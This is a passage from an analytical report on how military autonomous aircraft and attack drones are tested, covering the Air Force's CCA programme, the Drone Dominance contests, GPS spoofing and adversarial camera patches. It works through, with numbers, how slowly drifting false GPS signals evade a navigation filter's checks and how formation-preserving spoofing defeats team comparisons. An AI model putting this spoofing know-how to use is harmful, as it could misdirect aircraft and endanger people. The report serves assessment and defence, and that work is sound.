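3. They run the software on the aircraft's own computers on the ground, to make sure it does not slow or corrupt the flight software.
4. They make it send impossible commands, and then none at all, and confirm that the flight software keeps the aircraft within its limits.
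5. They repeat old missions in simulation and add new ones, because a better way of dividing targets might disrupt something else, such as the return to base.
6. They fly the update, beginning with gentle manoeuvres.
7. Security assessors look for new weaknesses, and officials decide whether the change requires a fresh review under Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons.

Most of the saving comes from not repeating the tests of handling, structure and engine. Suppose, with invented figures, that proving an aircraft's basic flying takes 100 flights, proving a supplier's mission software takes 40, and checking that a particular aircraft and mission software work together takes five. If each maker combined everything in one program, every combination would need all 140 flights.

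| Task | One combined program | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear three suppliers' software on two types of aircraft | 6 × 140 = 840 flights | (2 × 100) + (3 × 40) + (6 × 5) = 350 flights |
| Clear one supplier's update on both types | 2 × 140 = 280 flights | 40 + (2 × 5) = 50 flights |

The figure of 50 is right only if mission tests on one type also count for the other, which will not always be true. The Vengeance can carry missiles inside its body, where they add little to its radar signature, while the Fury carries them under its wings. A tactic that relies on approaching unseen might therefore succeed with the Vengeance and fail with the Fury. Flying all the mission tests on both types would raise the total to 90, still less than a third of 280.

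Public evidence that suppliers' software is interchangeable is promising but incomplete. In February 2026 the Air Force announced flights with Collins software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44. These flights showed that two companies could use the interface. Moving one company's software to the other aircraft and measuring the work required would be better evidence for the saving.

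### What the flights have tested

According to ExecutiveGov, the programme divides its testing among the makers, independent testers at Edwards Air Force Base and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base. The unit is meant to put ordinary operators in charge early. In April its personnel flew daily YFQ-44A sorties at Edwards without engineers or test pilots at the controls. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* says they inspected the aircraft, loaded weapons, started automatic taxi and takeoff, gave the aircraft tasks in flight, and handled the data afterwards.

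The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the exercise aimed to refine procedures for a "contested environment". That phrase can suggest more than the exercise tested, because crews can practise dispersing and supplying aircraft without enemy interference, and the Air Force did not report that anyone jammed a link. In August, the Air Force also completed its first evaluations of portable command posts for CCAs. Air Force Materiel Command says these covered physical mobility and software agility in simulated austere conditions, meaning places with few facilities.

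Both types have fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's shot in July, and its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* emphasises that humans kept oversight of weapon release. The YFQ-42A fired its missile at the end of November. According to the Air Force statement in Rogoway (2026), *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely.

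The target in both tests existed only as data, which is a sensible and safe way to test a launch. But the aircraft, the missile and the people overseeing them completed an attack on something that was not there, as an opponent who plants a false target would want them to. The tests were not designed to find out whether anyone would notice such a deception.

Flights with crewed aircraft are at an earlier stage. In September an FQ-42 flew in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E. *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35* (D'Urso, 2026) describes this as preparation for control from crewed aircraft. Formation flying is evidence about safe separation, and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) still placed actual teaming trials "on the horizon". By the end of November an F-22 pilot had controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first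 time, according to a headline that accompanied Rogoway's report. An F-35 had earlier teamed with an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, in a demonstration described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. That demonstration is useful evidence about cockpit controls but weaker evidence about a CCA's own links.

None of these accounts includes a result under jamming or spoofing, such as the share of tasks completed without a link or how far a false signal moved an aircraft. The Air Force may have run such tests in secret and would have good reason to hide the results from an opponent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the aircraft did well in such tests or never underwent them.

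The two official reports most likely to provide an independent view, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), contain no separate assessment of the CCA programme. Its absence from the report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is not surprising, because the first prototype had flown only weeks before the fiscal year ended. GAO's report does advise programmes that aim to deliver quickly to start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. Buying mission autonomy under its own contract fits the second part of that advice.

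DOT&E's results for other weapons suggest what to look for in a future CCA evaluation. The office found testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The causes of the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding and test ranges that could not provide realistic conditions. DOT&E also reports that testers examine cyber threats more often than electromagnetic spectrum threats such as jamming.

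Discussing the crash in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, defends its pace by saying that it accepts "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". For a fault like the autopilot's he is probably right, since losing an uncrewed aircraft in the desert is much better than losing several in a war. But ordinary flying exposes autopilot errors, while a weakness to deception may stay hidden through hundreds of flights unless testers play the opponent. Flying more often is therefore not enough to move the risk of deception from combat into testing.

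### The X-62A precedent

The Air Force had already let machine-learning software fly a fighter. The X-62A, operated by the Air Force Test Pilot School, is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental programs can fly it. In December 2022 it began flying under the control of programs that had learned air combat in simulation, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, but did not say which side won.

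Several protections made this possible. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned software, though DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft's control system could disconnect an experimental program that exceeded set limits and return to the normal F-16 controls. The team also started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to head-on attacks.

DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. Engineers probably could not have taken that much code through the full process in DO-178C, the civil software standard, between flights. DARPA's announcement did not describe how the team cleared each change. The team had tried the learned pilots in simulation, and the first flights differed somewhat from the simulated results. The team could discover those differences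 in the air because it had safety pilots and ordinary F-16 controls to fall back on.

A CCA has nobody on board to take over, and an operator's override depends on the radio link. Of the X-62A's main protections, only the automatic limits would certainly still work on a jammed CCA. The dogfights also tested flying and tactics more than resistance to deception. The X-62A had no fighter radar at the time and probably knew where its opponent was because the other aircraft shared its position. Another headline beside Rogoway's report describes a later flight in which an X-62A with an infrared search pod intercepted a T-38 trainer playing an enemy. Using a sensor to find the target makes the tests more like combat, but an opponent could try to fool the sensor.

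### When the picture of the battle is false

Suppose two CCAs are guarding the left side of a crewed fighter, and an opponent creates false radar contacts to the north. The mission autonomy sends both aircraft to intercept. They turn within structural limits and stay at a safe height and a proper distance from each other. The flight software therefore has no grounds to reject the commands, but the fighter's left side is now unguarded. A commander could not work out how often this would happen from the software's record of preventing unsafe manoeuvres, even if that record were perfect.

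Requiring a pilot to approve each shot helps if the pilot has a source of information other than the CCA. The pilot might check a contact with the fighter's own radar, but pilots often keep their radar off to stay hidden, and part of a CCA's purpose is to see what the fighter cannot. If the only evidence comes from a deceived CCA, a pilot who approves the shot repeats the CCA's mistake. If the opponent jams the link instead, the pilot cannot approve anything, and the Air Force has not published what a CCA does in that case.

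Because mission autonomy is separate from flight software, the Air Force has a way to recover once it understands a deception. A supplier can correct the mission autonomy, or the Air Force can license a rival's software, without reopening the flight safety case. Over a long war, that could matter more than any prewar test result. However, it does not help the crews who meet the deception first, and each hurried update gives an opponent another chance to tamper with the software on its way to the aircraft.

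Choosing one main supplier adds a common-cause risk. The Vengeance and the Fury differ in shape and flight software, but if both run the same mission autonomy, a false contact that deceives one will probably deceive the other. A-GRA would let the Air Force use two suppliers' programs in one formation, so an opponent might need two deceptions. This would work only if the programs were developed with different training data and methods, and pilots would have to learn how each program behaves.

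The contracts also affect what suppliers try to improve. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if it judges, from operators' feedback, that the software provides a combat capability that meets their needs. Operators who have flown only with clear links and true contacts will tend to favour software that does well in those conditions.

The common interface offers a fairly cheap remedy. Because all the suppliers must use A-GRA, testers could feed the same recorded missions, with false contacts and broken links added, to each supplier's software and compare how often it abandons its task or proposes a bad shot. These simulations would show testers which deceptions to try in flight, though they would not settle how the aircraft behave in real jamming. If the first competitive phase began with the June award, it will end in mid-December, and the Air Force could still include such missions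 in the second phase.

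## The US Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones for a few thousand dollars each, and it chooses them through contests instead of long certification. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a two-year effort costing $1.1 billion, with more than 200,000 drones in service by 2027. (The Department of War is the Defense Department's current name for itself.)

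Most of these drones are single weapons, not swarms. A soldier typically uses the drone's camera feed to steer it into one target, and the drones do not divide a task among themselves. But the Pentagon is separately buying software that would let one operator command many vehicles, and any weakness in the individual vehicles would also be present in the group.

### From contest to order

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the programme with the Test Resource Management Center. Each of the four phases includes a contest called a Gauntlet. In the first, at Fort Benning in early 2026, about 100 military personnel received two hours of training and then attacked stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The department ordered 30,000 drones. Officials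 told DefenseScoop that the leaderboard was "a snapshot" of performance in those missions and did not identify the best drones in the industry.

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Navy-run contracting channel, contains the rules for the second phase. Vendors could enter a drone for long-range strikes at 5 to 20 kilometres, for close-quarters attacks within 2 kilometres, or for both.

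| Stage | Who flies | What the vendor has to do | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Nobody | Declare that the drone meets the minimum requirements, and document its parts and production | Every vendor with an approved application |
| Qualifier | The vendor's pilots | Pass basic checks, then fly increasingly difficult tests | About ten vendors per mission |
| Production test | Nobody | Deliver 120 drones on time at a fixed price | Every vendor that delivers |
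| Gauntlet II | Military operators | Train the operators, who then fly scenarios that vendors have not fully seen | About five vendors per mission, who win orders |

The only airworthiness requirement at the qualifier is that the drone "must demonstrate safe and stable flight". That would be far too little for an aircraft that flies over towns, but it is easier to defend for a small weapon that soldiers use once. Warheads faced a stricter check and needed either approval from a joint weapon-safety review or a waiver before Gauntlet II. The Drone Dominance Program offered to help selected warhead makers through that review but did not guarantee approval.

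At the Gauntlet, evaluators score how well each system finds and destroys targets, including how quickly soldiers can launch it, how accurately it strikes and how much attention it requires. The operators also judge how easy it is to use and carry. The rest of the score covers the supply chain and the vendor's capacity to mass-produce drones. The department publishes the ranking but keeps the scoring method secret.

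The planned orders for each mission ranged from 8,000 drones for first place to 4,000 for fifth, at $4,500 per long-range drone and $3,500 per close-quarters drone. First place in the long-range mission was therefore worth $36 million, excluding munitions.

Forty-nine companies brought 79 systems to the June qualifier in Michigan. Gauntlet II followed at Fort Carson in Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Perennial Autonomy won the long-range contest and Neros the close-quarters one. The department then planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the ranked vendors. Neros's share was 14,000, because it also came third at long range, and Perennial's was 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

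Officials pointed to a large improvement in range. All 11 long-range drones reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. Some of that improvement comes from selection, because the June qualifier's rules excluded any long-range drone that could not fly 10 kilometres.

### Evidence about jamming, spoofing and lost links

The first Gauntlet provided little evidence about electronic attack. Operators flew its long-range mission "in a non-jamming environment", according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. The second phase was meant to be harder.

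| Condition | Phase II rules | Severity stated in the rules | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed radio links | Drones should be resilient to it | None | None |
| Satellite navigation denied | Drones should be resilient to it | None | None |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | Not mentioned | None | None |
| Command link cut completely | Continuing the mission is an optional advantage | None | None |

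Gauntlet II probably included real jamming. The department had told vendors to expect degraded or denied communications and satellite navigation, and called performance in those conditions "paramount". Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reported a plan for counter-drone specialists to play the enemy throughout the missions, with heavy jamming. But the department has not published what the specialists did or how many drones still hit their targets. Perennial, one of the winners, says its drones proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions", but this is the company's own assessment.

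The word "resilient" is hard to interpret without a stated severity. Over open ground, a jammer 100 metres from a drone delivers about 100 times as much power to it as the same jammer a kilometre away, so a drone could pass a test at the longer distance and fail at the shorter one. One qualifier task described its conditions only as an environment that mimics the electronic signatures of a city, which probably means background radio noise rather than signals directed at the drone. The department also reserved the right to place an order with a vendor that did not meet every objective.

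Gauntlet II averaged about 81 sorties per platform, enough to produce useful evidence. If testers had flown 27 of a drone's sorties against one jammer at a known distance and all had succeeded, they could be 95 per cent confident that the drone would fail less than about one time in nine in those conditions. That failure rate may be acceptable for a cheap weapon if soldiers can send several. A commander would need such figures more than a leaderboard ranking, and the department may have them.

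Tests that deny satellite navigation do not show how a drone responds to spoofing. A pilot who steers by camera may notice a false position or not need satellite navigation, but a drone that flies itself to a search area could go to the wrong place. The department favours drones that can navigate alone, so the programme needs spoofing tests more as its drones get better at doing so.

Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected, which should help when a jammer near the target cuts the link in the final seconds. Under Directive 3000.09, that drone is semi-autonomous. The department also listed automatic target recognition and the ability to continue a mission after the link fails as possible advantages in the contest. A drone that combined the two might need senior approval.

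Some vendors avoid radio altogether. Skycutter won the first Gauntlet with a drone that an operator can control through a fibre-optic cable, which counters jamming and spoofing, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The department tests such drones with and without the cable at the qualifier, but vendors that offer fibre have to supply it with only 10 per cent of their order, so a score earned with the cable is poor evidence about the other 90 per cent.

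### The Blue List and other component checks

The Pentagon examines drones' parts and software separately from their flying performance. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo from Hegseth, describes the Blue List as the department's list of approved uncrewed aircraft, components and software. The memo moved the list, also known as Blue UAS, from DIU to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees suppliers. Commanders can nominate drones for review. The Air Force Test Center's *DCMA champions ‘Drone Dominance’ objectives* describes a pilot in which three operational units nominated companies, and reviewers worked with the companies to solve problems as they arose.

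In Project G.I., another DIU competition, these checks came after a flying contest. Marines chose the drones they wanted, and the winners then faced a cybersecurity review and a check that their supply chains were free of Chinese parts and capital (Maher, 2025, *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge*).

Reviews of this type can find a banned camera or a known flaw in a radio's software, but they cannot show how the drone behaves when an opponent jams it or whether a painted pattern fools its target recognition. A part's origin is also only a rough guide to its safety. An American programmer can accidentally leave a flaw in a flight computer, and a parts list would not reveal poisoned training images.

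Drone Dominance sets stricter supply rules than US law does. In the second phase, for example, batteries and motors could not come from China or other restricted countries. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* notes that a drone can comply with the law and still be ineligible for future orders. These rules help keep production going in a war with China, but they probably protect less against manipulation, because an opponent has more to gain from tampering with a radio than with a motor.

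The programme required vendors to have a cybersecurity certificate before receiving a second-phase order. The certificate covers the company computers that hold government information, not the drones, and vendors could assess themselves. The department did not list an attempt to break into the drone among the qualifying checks or scored categories.

### Software for commanding many vehicles

The Pentagon began trying to connect its drones before it started running the Gauntlets. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of affordable drones within two years (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). By February 2024, a DIU official was saying that the effort would turn to the software needed to connect them (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next*).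 Contracts followed for resilient control software, meant to keep commands flowing over damaged networks, and for collaborative autonomy software, which lets vehicles coordinate their work and, like the control software, is much closer to a swarm than anything the Gauntlets require.

Replicator missed its August 2025 delivery goal. Defense One (2026) describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as essentially Replicator under a new name. In January 2026, that group, DIU and the Navy launched a $100 million prize for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU wanted software that could turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-screen instructions into orders for many types of vehicle (DIU, 2026).

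To address jamming, the guidance for entrants required software to work with intermittent connections and show operators accurately which vehicles they could still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. If a jammer cut off three of the eight surveillance aircraft but the display kept all eight icons on the map, the operator might believe that the whole valley was under watch. A better display would mark the three as unreachable, show the age of their last reports and predict what they would do next. Testers could cut links without warning and measure how long operators took to notice.

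The department announced on 19 November 2026 that the Orchestrator had advanced. Newsroom America's report of the announcement, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), says the evaluation covered how well operators could task, manage and understand vehicles of different types. The department has said what the software should do, but it has not announced a winner, a pass mark or any test under attack, and it has not yet shown that the software works while an opponent interferes. It will publish results when the challenge ends.

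A display that accurately shows what each vehicle reports also solves only part of the problem, because a hostile member that keeps sending plausible reports would appear healthy and connected. The Orchestrator would be a valuable target as well. An opponent has to deceive 20 operators or their equipment to misdirect 20 separately flown drones, but an intruder in the common software might redirect all 20 at once.

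### The search for somewhere to jam

Realistic tests need places where people may jam radio and satellite signals. In June 2025, DIU took five companies to a range in Alaska for four days of simulated electronic attack on navigation and control links. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025). At first the systems struggled to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than DIU had expected. Several improved before the trial ended. Officials also wanted to see whether a company could diagnose a failure and return the next day with a fix.

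DIU also created a Range Strike Group to find out what stops companies from testing in such conditions, and one of its early tasks was to identify policy hurdles. The Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission all regulate tests that interfere with GPS or communications, because jamming can spread beyond the range and affect airliners or emergency services.

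Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt of the Test Resource Management Center, speaking at a 2026 trade show, could offer no near-term solution to the shortage of places for realistic jamming. In a notice reposted by FedOps, the government acknowledged that existing systems had limited ability to reproduce contested electronic warfare and sought a new open-air system for testing navigation under GPS interference.

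For the third phase, the department planned a test site that would stay open longer and might include GPS jamming, so that companies could adapt their drones in weeks instead of months. Longer access may improve assurance more than a contest held once or twice a year, because vendors could repeat a failed test after each change. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page that gives vendors the official documents, lists a software safety programme for armed drones among the third-phase papers. Gauntlet III should begin in spring 2027.

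### Cheap drones and shared weaknesses

Burkardt defended the programme's speed by saying that officials were happy to get a "60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. He estimated that each cycle of battlefield adaptation takes about 45 days. At that pace, a two-year certification could approve a drone that opponents had learned to defeat many months earlier. Low prices also make losses easier to accept. If a jammer brings down a $4,500 drone, the soldier can launch another, and engineers may learn from the loss.

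This argument is stronger for drones that miss than for drones that hit the wrong target. A cheap drone that has been deceived can still kill friendly troops or civilians, and a failed attack can leave soldiers exposed to the enemy it was meant to stop. Pressure to lower prices may also make the drones less resistant to attack. The department wants to cut the unit cost to about $3,000, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* questions how much money such targets leave for improvements when American parts already cost more.

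Buying in volume creates the bigger risk, because thousands of drones running identical software can all fail from the same cause. Neros won both its orders with the same platform, which will make up almost a quarter of the planned 60,000 drones. One drone recovered after a crash could therefore help an opponent defeat the others of its type.

Having nine companies on the two leaderboards reduces that risk compared with a single winner, but it may do so by less than it appears. Burkardt advised losing companies to become suppliers to the winners, so one company's radio could end up in several brands of drone. The department already collects a list of parts from each vendor. Officials could compare those lists to find shared radios, flight computers and software, then concentrate jamming and intrusion tests on the most common ones. They would also know which units to warn if a shared part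 failed.

Quick fixes help only if they reach the drones soldiers already have. The second-phase request required vendors to update manuals when they changed a design, but it set no terms for updating drones already delivered. The government also accepted limited rights to technical data, so it cannot pass that data to another company, with few exceptions such as emergency repair. If a new jammer defeats a drone model, the army may have to rely on the original vendor for a patch and then install it on thousands of drones in storage.

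## Tests of false satellite signals and deceptive images

The rules for the second Drone Dominance contest did not mention spoofing, although researchers had shown fourteen years earlier that false GPS signals could send a drone towards the ground. Later work has clarified which false signals a navigation system will accept. Experiments with deceptive images have produced less consistent results, and how well a pattern works on a computer has been a poor guide to how well it works when printed. In both kinds of test, results depend so heavily on the form of the deception that a certifier who tries only one form learns little about the others.

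### The White Sands test

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tested a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone, a Hornet Mini, was about 1.5 metres long, weighed about 4.5 kilograms and was typical of those flown by police. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the team tested it exactly as the manufacturer sold it.

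Todd Humphreys' research team at the University of Texas at Austin sent false civil GPS signals from 620 metres away to a drone that was hovering about 18 metres up and holding its position automatically. The drone's receiver accepted the signals at once. When they indicated that the drone was climbing, its flight controller made it descend to compensate. AIN (2012), an aviation news service, reports that a manual override stopped the descent about three metres above the ground. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the demonstration as the first of its kind.

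The drone also had an altimeter, and its software ignored the height that GPS reported. But the software used vertical speed from GPS to predict the drone's next height, then corrected that prediction with the altimeter, so a false speed still corrupted the result. An assessor working from a parts list would have wrongly counted GPS and the altimeter as independent sources of height.

The test was limited to one drone, which hovered at a known place and relied on open civil signals. The researchers controlled it only briefly, with a safety pilot ready to take over. They needed to know its true position to within metres, in real time, because their false signals had broken the autopilot's normal feedback. Shepard and colleagues conclude that crashing a drone this way is easy but steering it precisely is difficult. The test proved that a product on sale had this weakness, but it could not show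 how often an attack would succeed against a moving team of drones.

Six months earlier, Iran had captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said false GPS signals had guided it down. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They mention a conjecture that it switched to civil signals when someone jammed the military ones. Whether or not that happened, testers need to examine backup modes too, because an aircraft that falls back on open signals loses the protection of encryption.

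### How a navigation filter checks a position

Most drones combine their sensor readings in a navigation filter. At each update, the filter predicts the aircraft's position from its last estimate and the inertial sensors, then compares this prediction with the position from the satellite receiver. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter rejects the received position. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards that position, by a fraction called the gain.

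Suppose a hovering drone has perfect inertial sensors, and its filter has a threshold of 15 metres and a gain of 0.2. If a false signal suddenly puts the drone 50 metres to the east, the filter rejects the signal because the difference exceeds the threshold, and the estimate stays correct.

Now suppose the false position moves east by only 1 metre per update. At the first update the difference is 1 metre, so the filter accepts the position and moves its estimate by 0.2 metres. At the second, the false position is 2 metres east and the difference is 1.8 metres. The difference grows more slowly with each update and levels off at 5 metres, where each correction is 0.2 × 5 = 1 metre, equal to the drift. Because the difference stays well below 15 metres, the filter accepts every false position.

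| False signal | Difference the filter measures | Filter's response | Error in the estimate after 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 50 m | 50 m | Rejects it | None |
| Drift of 1 m per update | Settles at 5 m | Accepts it | 296 m |
| Drift of 3 m per update | Approaches 15 m but never exceeds it | Accepts it | 888 m |
| Drift of 4 m per update | Passes 15 m at the seventh update | Rejects it from then on | 12 m |

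A test programme has to vary the form of the attack as well as its size. The drone would pass tests with position jumps of 50, 100 and 200 metres, but a drift of 1 metre per update produces a larger error than any of those jumps would have. A certifier who tested only the jumps might wrongly conclude that the drone resists large attacks.

Adjusting the filter does not solve the problem. A threshold below 5 metres would catch the 1-metre drift, but it would also reject many genuine positions near trees and buildings, where reflections disturb the signal. With a gain of 0.05, the difference would grow towards 20 metres and the filter would reject the drift. But the difference would grow in the same way if the satellite signal were genuine and the inertial sensors were drifting by 1 metre per update. Because the filter uses only the difference, it would then reject the correct source. Real filters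 also estimate speed and their own uncertainty, but they still need independent information to identify which source is wrong.

### Defences and their costs

Designers can obtain that information in several ways. Shepard and colleagues compared some of them in 2012 and warned that even the most effective are not foolproof.

| Defence | How it exposes a false signal | Main cost | What it can miss |
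|---|---|---|---|
| Civil signal authentication | The receiver checks a cryptographic signature | Compatible receivers, and a wait between checks | Genuine signals that arrive late |
| Military codes | Only holders of secret keys can produce or use the signal | Key management, and protected receivers in aircraft that an enemy may capture | An attack on a civil backup mode |
| Signal power meter | It warns of unusually strong signals | Low | False signals only slightly stronger than the true ones |
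| Direction-sensing antennas | False signals come from the wrong part of the sky | Extra antennas, weight and money | False signals from several plausible directions |
| Inertial sensors | They measure movement without any outside signal | Accurate sensors are expensive | Slow drift |
| Camera matched to a map | It gives a separate position | Computing power and current maps | Errors that build up between matches, or under cloud |
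| Comparison between teammates | Reported positions do not fit the distances between aircraft | Precise ranging and radio traffic | A shift that moves the whole team together |

Europe's Galileo satellites offer a civil authentication service called OSNMA, which lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from Galileo. In *Securing the Skies*, Wieczorek and Morier report that two projects, DEGREE and GEODESY, successfully tested drone flight controllers with OSNMA, but they give no figures. A receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, and an authentic message does not prove that its signal arrived on time. The paper therefore overstates the protection when it describes OSNMA's purpose as ensuring that nobody can falsify the positioning data.

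The interval between checks also matters. Shepard and colleagues noted that the civil GPS authentication schemes proposed in 2012 would have checked each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. At one update per second, the example's drift of 1 metre per update would move the drone's position estimate by almost 300 metres in that time.

If an inertial sensor overstates acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. An attacker who shifts the false position slowly can keep the drift within the error that designers expect from the sensors.

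A camera provides a position that does not deteriorate in this way. Suppose the hovering drone matches its camera image to a map every 30 seconds and raises an alarm if the camera and the filter disagree by more than 20 metres. At one update per second, a drift of 1 metre per update can produce an error of about 49 metres before the alarm, if the attack begins at the worst moment. A drift of 3 metres per update, which the filter also accepts, can produce 108 metres. The filter stops the drift of 4 metres per update after an error of 12 metres. The most damaging attack against this combination of defences therefore uses an intermediate drift rate, so testers have to search the range between the slowest and fastest attacks.

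### Comparing positions across a team

If one source sends the same false satellite signals to a whole formation, every drone calculates nearly the same position. Any drone that can measure the distance to its neighbours then has evidence that something is wrong, which is a defence that a lone drone lacks.

A more elaborate attack moves all the calculated positions by nearly the same amount. If each of the eight surveillance aircraft calculates that it is 300 metres east of its true position, the distances between them still look right. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes an earlier version of this attack, called GNSS-WASP, which its designers tested on commercial receivers. The calculated distance between two receivers about 10 metres apart was off by an average of only 0.97 metres, which is easy to mistake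 for ordinary noise.

Park and Yoo looked for signs of false signals in the drones' raw satellite measurements. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches every drone in a small formation from almost the same direction. A transmitter a few kilometres away lies in a slightly different direction from each drone. Across a formation 90 metres wide, this changes the distance the signal travels by 20 to 40 centimetres, in a pattern a real satellite would not produce. The drones pool their measurements, remove the effects of clock errors and other unknowns, and test whether that pattern remains.

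In simulations with 16 drones and transmitters 5 kilometres away, the older comparison of positions detected the attack in at most 5 per cent of ten-second periods. The new test detected it in 13 to 60 per cent of periods in straight flight, depending on which satellites were overhead. When the formation turned, the rate rose to between 47 and 86 per cent with ordinary receivers, and to 100 per cent with receivers that measure the signals' Doppler shift, and hence relative speed, very precisely. Turning helps because the drones then move at different velocities, which adds a second pattern to the measurements. A team that suspected spoofing could therefore turn to check, but this would interrupt its surveillance.

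The test runs every ten seconds, with a 13 per cent chance of detection each time. If successive periods were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would reach 98 per cent within five minutes. The designers set the false alarm rate at one period in 512, so genuine signals could trigger an alarm about every 85 minutes. The operator should expect at least one false alarm on a two-hour patrol. Lowering the false alarm rate would also delay the detection of real attacks.

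The defence needs no extra antennas, and a wider formation strengthens it greatly. With 90 metres between the outermost drones, the chance of detection in ten seconds of straight flight falls below half once the transmitters are more than 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres away. For a formation 300 metres wide, that distance is 42 to 65 kilometres. But these figures come from simulations in which the drones' relative positions are known to within about 10 centimetres, which would be difficult to achieve with eight aircraft spread across a valley. The drones also need working radios and teammates that do not send false data. An alarm does not reveal the drones' true position, so at least some of them need another way to find it, such as a camera and a map.

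Park and Yoo used simulations, without flying aircraft or transmitting signals, and in most of them they assumed that receiver errors vary randomly from one second to the next. Real errors can persist longer, so flight tests could give different rates. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2025 trial in Alaska subjected flying systems to simulated electronic attack, but a report that they struggled does not measure how far a false signal moved them. In a useful team trial, testers would independently record each aircraft's true position and publish the error at the moment of the alarm, or at least give it to the certifier.

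### Patterns that deceive aerial cameras

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes recognition software miss an object. Researchers usually test one by pasting it into digital images, so the tests leave out the effects of printing, light, distance and viewing angle.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built some of those effects into the design of their roof decals. They limited the decals to colours a particular printer could reproduce, the size of a vehicle's flat panels, and details an airborne camera could still resolve. They then tested the decals in 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles not used in the design.

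The researchers compared each patch with an ordinary decal of the same size, because any object on a roof can confuse recognition software. Against four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, the patches raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the decal did. For one detector, the patch succeeded in 5.3 per cent of cases and the decal in 4.9 per cent. Without that comparison, a tester would have wrongly attributed almost the whole effect to the patch's pattern. The patches were far more effective against some models that label every pixel in an image, raising the failure rate of the most vulnerable one by almost 60 percentage points.

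The success rate also depended on height and viewing angle. Against one of the pixel-labelling models, the rate for views from nearly overhead fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to about 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 29 per cent for views within 10 degrees of overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. A team might exploit this by having a second aircraft, even one running the same software, look at the same place from the side.

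In a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to the models. In the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulation's range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. In simulation, the decal's success rate from nearly overhead was 12.1 per cent, so it seems at first to have failed outside the simulation.

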